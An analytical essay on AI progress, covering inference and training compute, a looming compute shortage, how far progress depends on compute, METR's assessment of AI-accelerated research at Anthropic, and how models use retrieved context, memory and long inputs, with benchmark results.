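Epoch AI researchers had earlier estimated that the split was about even, using Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. Even with reasoning off, its outputs were about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's, and Ord's method corrects for this.

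The comparison covers only one pair from the first generation of reasoning models, and Ord had to assume that Sonnet 3.6 was the base for Sonnet 3.7. He acknowledges that outsiders can't easily repeat it for later generations, because public comparisons include the effects of every other improvement. The split is also more informative about costs than about what caused the gains. On the mathematics test, Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long because reinforcement learning had trained it to do so. A developer who skipped that training and let Sonnet 3.6 write 30 times as much would have no reason to expect the same 28 points.

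### Whether the cost lasts

If most of the gain depends on longer reasoning, the added cost recurs with every question. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but a model that writes 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to run for each customer.

Developers can turn some of this recurring cost back into a training cost through distillation. They let a strong model reason at length, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and train a later or smaller model to imitate them. The new model can often reach the answer with less reasoning. Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using inference during training might revive the scaling of pretraining.

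Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, through distillation, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

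Epoch concedes that the trend may look better than it is, because distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere. It also agrees with Ord that new, harder tasks often require long outputs, so the first customers pay a lot. I find the two positions fairly compatible, since last year's abilities can keep getting cheaper while the newest ones stay expensive.

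A model's bill can also be high because it did a bigger job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends comparing the cost with what a person would charge. If a model does a $100 job for $10 and later an $800 job for $80, its bill has risen eightfold but is still a tenth of the human price. Developers could repeat that kind of progress for a long time. If the bill for the same $100 job rose from $10 to $80, another such increase would make the model more expensive than a person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger jobs at a similar fraction of human cost, but the post's charts use invented data, so this is still a guess.

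### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5 shows that a developer could make progress without a larger training run. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had kept to its earlier scaling pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's whole final training run, including reinforcement learning, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

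Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the new methods produces about the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them.

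OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks competitive pressure left OpenAI too little time to do so, and that it also lacked the training tasks and the computing power for the necessary experiments, which cost more on a large model. The final training run got smaller, but OpenAI's total spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

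Epoch also estimated that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's figures, tripling reinforcement learning compute is equivalent to only about a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. Both estimates are rough, and they may describe different stages, since the earliest reinforcement learning probably brought the easiest gains.

Epoch expected the savings to end within about a year, once post-training made up most of the training compute, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, but its talk of big bets on pretraining suggests that Epoch was right.

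### Competition for the same chips

GPT-5 is good evidence against a simple version of the forecast, in which progress must slow as soon as pretraining runs stop growing. But reinforcement learning and answering customers' queries also require chips, so a limit on total computing power would still restrict them.

Reinforcement learning uses chips most heavily when the model generates its attempts, which is the same work as answering customers. Faster inference therefore also makes training cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or customers. OpenAI's researchers are also now heavy users of their own models. Their use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

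Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. The demand figure is a rough proxy, based partly on the number of tokens Google processes. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. Epoch expects the best models to become more expensive and ordinary users to switch to smaller ones, which would keep improving. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) quotes the head of the AI company Writer, who expects developers to raise prices when they go public.

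There is still a lot of computing capacity to share out. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running on frontier models at once. A developer can also move chips from serving customers to training if it is willing to give up the revenue.

Developers can't repeat the rapid growth of post-training compute from a tiny base. Epoch cites an estimate that it could grow tenfold every four months while it was a small part of the total. Once it takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's supply of chips. If that supply grows 3.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes almost two years. New problems, better checkers and better training recipes could still increase the gains from a given amount of compute, and developers could collect some of those problems from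 live users.

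## How much progress would slow if compute growth slowed

If the chip supply grew more slowly, the effect on progress would depend on how much progress comes from extra compute rather than better methods, and on whether researchers need extra compute to find those methods.

### The pace so far

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has not slowed. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is nearly 16 points a year, slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the leading models from September 2024 onwards. Epoch finds that progress clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but adds that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

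The index is least precise for the newest models, which have saturated many of its benchmarks. By the ECI formula, a rise in capability that adds one point to a score of 50% would add less than a tenth of a point to a score of 98% on the same benchmark. Very low scores have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one can both score 0%.

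Time horizons are even harder to interpret. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly exhausted the test suite, which contains few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long those would take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and treats any measurement above 16 as unreliable.

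METR has since extended the suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

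These results show that models are poor at judgement, but a single round of testing can't measure how fast they are improving at it. Progress has not slowed on tasks that software can check. The forecast's second claim therefore has to rest on a model of what would happen if compute growth slowed.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Researchers usually combine the two sources of progress into effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is how far better methods stretch it. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, A has tripled. When compute grows c-fold a year and A grows a-fold, compute's share of the progress is

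ln(c) / (ln(c) + ln(a))

The value of c has averaged about 5 since 2020. The value of a is much less certain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) used published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, so A grew 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer datasets and better recipes together cut the compute needed about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, which implies about 1.9-fold a year.

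If algorithmic efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year, compute accounts for 73% of progress. The share falls to 61% at 2.8-fold and 49% at 5.3-fold. An even split between compute and algorithms, which people often assume for simplicity, therefore requires algorithmic progress near the top of this range.

One reason for the disagreement is that a method's value can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) started from an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations, tested in small experiments, accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from switching from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage was modest in small runs and grew with compute.

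Suppose the reducible loss shrinks as C^(−0.10) with an old design and as C^(−0.15) with a new one, where C is training compute, and that the two perform equally well at some starting level of compute. At 10,000 times that level, the old design would need 100 times as much compute to match the new one. At a million times, it would need 1,000 times as much. An analyst who compares old and new models would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those two points, even though the new design hadn't changed. That improvement would not have appeared if compute had stayed constant.

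This makes a compute slowdown look worse, since some of the progress credited to algorithms would disappear along with the growth in compute. It may apply less to recent years, because the researchers found that many of the other innovations they tested depend little on scale, and developers have not replaced the transformer. Small experiments like Patel and Han's should measure innovations that depend little on scale fairly well, but they would miss most of the benefit of a new design that works best in large runs.

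With a single value for a, the equation also treats training as the only use of compute and assumes that methods improve every ability equally. Neither is true of reinforcement learning, which improved mathematics and coding far more than it improved judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, with 7.5 points coming from compute and 7.5 from better methods. Suppose compute growth then falls from 5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what would happen if spending stayed flat and only the chips improved. On a logarithmic scale, the new growth rate is ln(1.5)/ln(5), or about 25%, of the old one.

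Compute's contribution drops from 7.5 points a year to 1.9, a 75% reduction. If methods keep improving as before, they still add 7.5 points, so the index gains 9.4 points a year. If the search for better methods depends fully on compute, their contribution also drops to 1.9 points, and the index gains 3.8 points a year.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the pace METR measured.

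| Yearly growth in compute | Points a year if methods don't depend on compute | Points a year if they depend on it fully | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 | 15 | 4 months |
| 3.2-fold | 12.9 | 10.8 | 4.6 to 5.5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 11.8 | 8.5 | 5.1 to 7 months |
| 1.5-fold | 9.4 | 3.8 | 6.4 to 16 months |

Even if improvements in methods depend entirely on compute, progress would continue at more than half its old speed if training runs only stopped getting longer (3.2-fold compute growth) or if training compute grew only as fast as chip sales (2.5-fold). Progress would fall to a quarter of its old speed only if spending stopped growing.

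The even split makes the first column of results, which assumes methods don't depend on compute, slightly too favourable. If compute accounts for 73% of progress, the gain in that column at 1.5-fold growth is 6.8 points a year instead of 9.4. The second column doesn't change, because it assumes everything depends on compute, so the split doesn't affect the result.

### When research itself needs compute

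*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the case for full dependence. Its model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y is some function of effective compute:

Y = F(A·C)

The second, which economists use for the growth of ideas, gives the speed at which methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much more they discover with more of it, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

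growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experiments get a constant share of a developer's compute, E and C slow together, and A eventually slows in the same proportion. In the worked example, progress is then 3.8 points a year.

The full slowdown would take time to arrive. Suppose that λ is 0.5 (an invented value), so that quadrupling the experiments doubles the speed at which methods improve. When compute growth drops from 5-fold to 1.5-fold, researchers still have the chips they had before, so methods at first improve at the old speed. The index gains 9.4 points a year right after the drop, 6.7 a year later, 5.7 after two years and 4.5 after five. The two columns of the table could therefore describe the same slowdown at different times. People who watched only the first few months would wrongly conclude that algorithms didn't depend on compute.

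The model's weak point is that it treats experiments as the only input to research, leaving out the work of people and AI systems. If a developer could replace some experiments with more careful thought, methods would improve faster than the model predicts. But a researcher with many ideas and no chips to test them on makes little progress. Most of the dispute over the second claim is about how well more research labour can make up for fewer experiments. By late 2026, at least one developer was using AI to add a great deal of that labour.

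### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in its own research. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

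METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, most of which were used to analyse the data. According to passages of the study quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, training compute by area, headcount, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

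The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

This ratio depends on which models METR includes. Three of the models, which finished training between July and October, were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, as 1.7. thezvi concedes that, with only released models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and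 including every developer's models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam favours a variant of the first explanation, in which much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated and consist mainly of tasks that are easy to check. However, METR thinks it may be underestimating the acceleration if research automation is still speeding up.

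METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez lists other possible causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI now contributes a little under 40% of Anthropic's current pace of progress, because more than half of that pace is the rate from before the acceleration.

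Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and doesn't yet make the most important contributions on its own. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into equal gains for the company.

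The 80% figure is the hardest in the study to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

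In a companion study published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's warning threshold, the point where AI doubles the speed of the company's progress. Anthropic told the public in August that it had not reached this threshold, but METR thinks that the models of mid-July may already have crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's criticism is therefore more about how Anthropic described an estimate so close to the threshold than about the estimate itself.

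### What the acceleration means for a compute slowdown

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of what it found, but Anthropic's compute still kept growing throughout. Nobody has observed what Anthropic's research would achieve if that growth slowed, so METR's finding is not evidence that progress no longer needs compute.

Applying the ratio of 1.9 to the worked example raises total gains from 15 points a year to 28.5. If compute still contributes 7.5 points, the contribution of everything else rises from 7.5 to 21. Suppose compute growth then falls from 5-fold to 1.5-fold. If methods don't depend on compute, gains would be 22.9 points a year, which is still faster than before the acceleration. If methods depend on it fully, gains would fall to 7.2 points a year. The acceleration thus makes a slowdown in progress less likely in the first case and much larger in the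 second.

An analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano points towards the second case. According to Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it is still unclear how much of the gain came from AI. The equation for the growth of ideas shows how faster growth in inputs alone could speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, a developer that suddenly quadruples its experiments will improve its methods twice as fast for a time, even if its people and AI systems are no better at finding ideas than before.

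The economists and METR may agree more than they seem to. Training compute is only one of a developer's inputs, and ruling it out leaves experiments, staff, data and AI agents. Developers pay for agents and also use them to do research, so a dollar spent on agents could count as spending in one analysis and as AI's contribution in the other. The amounts have become large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

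If rising spending explains most of the acceleration, the acceleration should fade once spending grows more slowly. If agents are instead getting better at research per dollar, the gains could continue on a flat budget. METR (2026) pointed out in July that separating these explanations requires estimates of what human researchers and training compute contributed. The necessary data become available only after a developer has trained the improved model, and Anthropic redacted its estimates.

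The scarcity of compute relative to research labour also matters. Thomas Kwa, in another July note for METR (2026), guessed that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would make overall research only twice as fast, because experiments would still need as many chips as before. If speed rises as a fixed power of productivity, his guess implies an exponent of about 0.55. The 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would then make research about four times as fast, which is twice what METR found. Either the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or the shortage of compute slows them more than Kwa expected.

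When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. They value the agents, but not enough to give up most of their compute for them. The survey asked about hypothetical trades over a short period, so it is only a rough guide to how well agents can replace compute.

### Forecasts of the pace

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures and expects its Claude models to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks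 near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This requires the current trend to continue through the last and probably hardest parts of the work.

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a central range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, was too fast. Its chart showed that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months, whereas Todd extrapolates a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

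Other analysts thought the 2026 jump might be temporary. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview with more compute than its earlier trend would suggest. If so, later models would improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than before the jump. METR's conclusion about training compute counts against this explanation, and the three newer models continued the steep rise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found little unusual in METR's time horizons that spring, with Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success and about on it at 80%.

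The forecasts of a compute-driven slowdown concern the period from about 2028, so they could be right even if progress stays fast throughout 2027. Nesov expects spending on training systems to level off after 2028. In *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, METR's Joel Becker (2025) asked how much later AI would manage a task that takes a person a month if compute growth slowed around 2028.

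Progress since Becker's talk has changed the answer to his question. Naam puts the 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will pass a working month of about 170 hours before 2028, too early for the slowdown to delay that milestone, and reach 256 hours by early 2028. On the same trend, it would reach tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, 12 months later. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold in early 2028, the wait for year-long tasks would be about 19 months if methods didn't depend on compute and almost four years if they depended on it fully.

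## Giving a model user data while it works

Most products that use a person's data put it into the model's context window and leave the weights unchanged. Suppose an accounting firm asks a model to book an invoice for repairs to a client's delivery van.

Before the request arrives, the firm's software has split its ledgers, house rules and old correspondence into passages of a few hundred tokens. A small separate model has turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages on similar subjects. The software now turns the request into a vector q as well and scores every stored passage p by

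similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The software copies the highest-scoring passages, perhaps 20 of them, into the context window, along with its standing instructions, any saved notes about the client, and the invoice.

The model computes its answer from everything in the window. For each token it writes, a mechanism called attention compares the current position with all earlier tokens and takes information mainly from those that match best. If last year's ledger lists van repairs under account 7320, that entry makes "7320" a likely next token, even though the model never saw the firm's accounts in training.

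The software has to be selective because the firm has far more text than fits in the model's context window. By the earlier estimate, 100 employees write about 60 million tokens a year, so a window of a million tokens would hold about four working days of their writing.

### What each method keeps and loses

Instead of using a store, the firm could put ten past invoices, with their correct accounts, at the top of the request. The model infers the pattern and continues it, which is known as in-context learning. The examples stay in the window word for word until the session ends. But *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few examples mainly convey the format of a task or a rough rule of thumb. If all ten invoices are for vans that the client owns, the model may wrongly treat a leased van the same way, and the entry will look normal.

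Selecting passages by similarity, as in the invoice example, is called retrieval. It keeps the original documents intact, but the model receives only the passages that the search picks out. The firm may have a rule that a partner must approve vehicle costs above £500, but the rule may be in a chapter on signatures that looks nothing like a repair invoice. If the search misses that chapter, the model books the invoice without approval, and nothing in its answer shows that a rule was missing.

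A model with search tools can write its own queries, read the results and search again, so it might find the signature chapter after noticing a mention of approvals somewhere else. But it may stop too soon. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to complete a job, on jobs that required more and more reading. Most models made more tool calls as the material grew to 96,000 tokens, but the number barely rose beyond that. Two of the better models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, pulled in far more text than the open models. When the material no longer fitted in the window, the software cut off the oldest part and the models had to fetch it again.

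Saved memories are short notes, such as "this client leases its vans", that the software stores and adds to later sessions. They record a conclusion without its circumstances, including how long it will stay true. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT lists places in Singapore because of an old note about a trip.

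On a long job, the context window fills up. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why a fix failed, so the model may later try the same fix again. Losses also add up with each summary. If every summary kept 90% of the remaining details that turn out to matter (an invented figure), 59% would be left after five.

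With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative for its coding tool, Codex. The model keeps running notes and can search earlier context windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes.

### The memory cost of a long context

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a key and a value for it. Later tokens use the key to judge whether the token is relevant to them, and the value holds the information they take from it. The system stores both so that it need not compute them again for every new token. The size of this store, called the KV cache, is

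2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Tencent's Hy3, a 2026 model, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, a token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens would take about 328 GB.

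Hy3's 295 billion parameters take up 590 GB at the same precision. One copy of the weights can serve many users at once, but each user's context needs its own cache, so the caches for two users with a million tokens each would take up more memory than the weights. Memory is scarce and expensive, so developers have a strong reason to shrink the cache.

They have several ways to do so:

- Grouped-query attention lets several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Hy3 has 64 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads. Without sharing, a million tokens would take 2.6 TB.
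- Quantisation stores each number less precisely. One byte instead of two would cut the 328 GB to 164 GB.
- Sliding-window attention lets some layers look back only a short distance. If 60 of the 80 layers kept just the last 4,096 tokens, the total would be about 83 GB.
- Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values.
- Eviction deletes the keys and values of tokens that have received little attention so far, at the risk of deleting something that a later question needs.

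Customers also pay for what they put into the context window. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens, so a request with a million tokens of files costs about $10 for input alone, compared with 10 cents for a request with 10,000 well-chosen tokens. OpenAI charges separate rates for text that its system has already processed and cached.

### Whether models learn from what they receive

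A model can answer a question about a supplied document well by using the document or by recalling something similar from its pretraining text. CL-bench, which Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, is designed to rule out recall. Experts wrote 500 contexts around knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They invented some of it, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real facts and used very new or obscure material. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the benchmark's 1,899 tasks.

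The inputs average about 10,400 tokens and contain everything the model needs, so a failed search can't explain a wrong answer. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and the model has to meet all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the solutions. Dou and colleagues report over 90% agreement between GPT-5.1 and two other models, and over 90% accuracy in a human check of 100 solutions. Because each task has so many requirements, about 15% of fully correct solutions would fail if the grader wrongly rejected just 1% of the requirements a model had met.

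The ten models in the first test solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to work out a rule from data or reason inside a simulated environment. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by only 2.5 points. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%, so progress on other tests doesn't always carry over to this one.

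In one task, a user wanted a drone to make an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call it. But its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination, all of which were in the context.

The strict scoring makes models look worse than a user might find them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved 22.6% of the tasks. The paper calls most of the failures near-misses, which seems generous, since only 281 of the failed tasks, about a fifth, missed just one requirement. Its averages imply that a failed solution met about 64% of its requirements, so a user such as an accountant would still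 have a lot to correct.

Zhong and colleagues then tried twelve published methods for retrieval, memory and self-checking. Ten scored lower than giving GPT-5.1 the whole context, and the best gained less than a point. The contexts in CL-bench already fit in the model's window, so selecting passages could only remove material. Retrieval could still help a firm with 60 million tokens of files.

The study is more useful for its analysis of mistakes. In three-quarters of the solutions that missed exactly one requirement, the missed requirement was a local rule about something like format, order or special cases. For example, one manual requires a log to contain an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing, so a model that spots the missing number but words the warning differently fails. Only 23% of such rules could be guessed from the user's request, although 96% could be traced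 to the context. A search for text that resembles the request will therefore miss many of them, as it missed the accounting firm's approval rule.

Models can find these rules if someone tells them to look. Zhong and colleagues had models list the rules in the context before answering, then check the answer against the list and fix any violations. The lists covered 94% of the rule-type requirements in the benchmark. Scores rose to 28.1% for GPT-5.1, from 16.1% to 22.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 14.1% to 19.4% for Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model.

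Scores for newer models are scarce. As of December 2026, AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench Leaderboard* lists only three, with Hy3 first at 23.8%. Tencent made Hy3 and helped create the benchmark. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra don't include CL-bench. On this evidence, the best models of late 2025 were poor at learning from unfamiliar material, but the published scores don't show how much better the best models are now.

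A user's own data is usually messier than a manual. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test of 405 tasks built on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of what people did. These materials are closer to what a personal assistant would work with.

Dou and colleagues expect better context learning to bring the next big leap in model intelligence. Their main proposal is to train models on documents full of unfamiliar knowledge, so that the models learn to rely on the context. The accounting firm would then get more out of its ledger because the general model had improved, so their prediction supports the forecast's third claim less than it seems to.

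### How accuracy changes with length

Giving a model more material can make its answers worse. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context, and every model did worse with the longer context. Many also made up answers more often. When asked about something that wasn't in the documents, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12% of the time at 128,000. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%.

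A model's accuracy can drop long before its context window is full. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, and two recent large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Jev's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 93.5% with 4,000–8,000 tokens of context to 74.5% with around 20,000, and the other two also lost accuracy beyond 16,000. All three were worst at using evidence near the middle of the context.

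In comparisons like Jev's, the long examples are different questions from the short ones, so they may be harder for reasons other than length. The same problem affects CL-bench, where every model solved fewer tasks as inputs got longer. A fairer test keeps the question the same and adds irrelevant text around the evidence. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) did this with two well-known question sets. Accuracy fell markedly on HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining facts from different articles, but changed little on SQuAD, where a single passage contains the answer.

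Other studies show a similar spread. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models usually checked claims less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, even though the right evidence was always present. Two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 and then partly recovered. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) found almost no loss in Llama-3.1-70B when the researchers added 15,000 words. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98%, or one more wrong answer out of 200, but the questions were easy for the model to begin with.

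Longer material seems to hurt agents more, perhaps because they must track many facts at once. In LOCA-bench, most models completed over 70% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Accuracy fell quickly for all of them as the material grew, and at the longer lengths the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

The newest models are much better at finding things in long inputs. OpenAI uses a test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce its reply to a particular one. OpenAI reports that at 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. A model that can do this should find the right ledger entry among a million tokens, but the test doesn't measure whether it can apply a year's worth of house rules to an unusual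 invoice.

### Memory in commercial products

OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in April 2024. At first, ChatGPT wrote a note only when given a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and notes what seems useful. The 2026 version also updates its notes as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on other sources, including uploaded files and connected apps.

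Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own test results.

| OpenAI's test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

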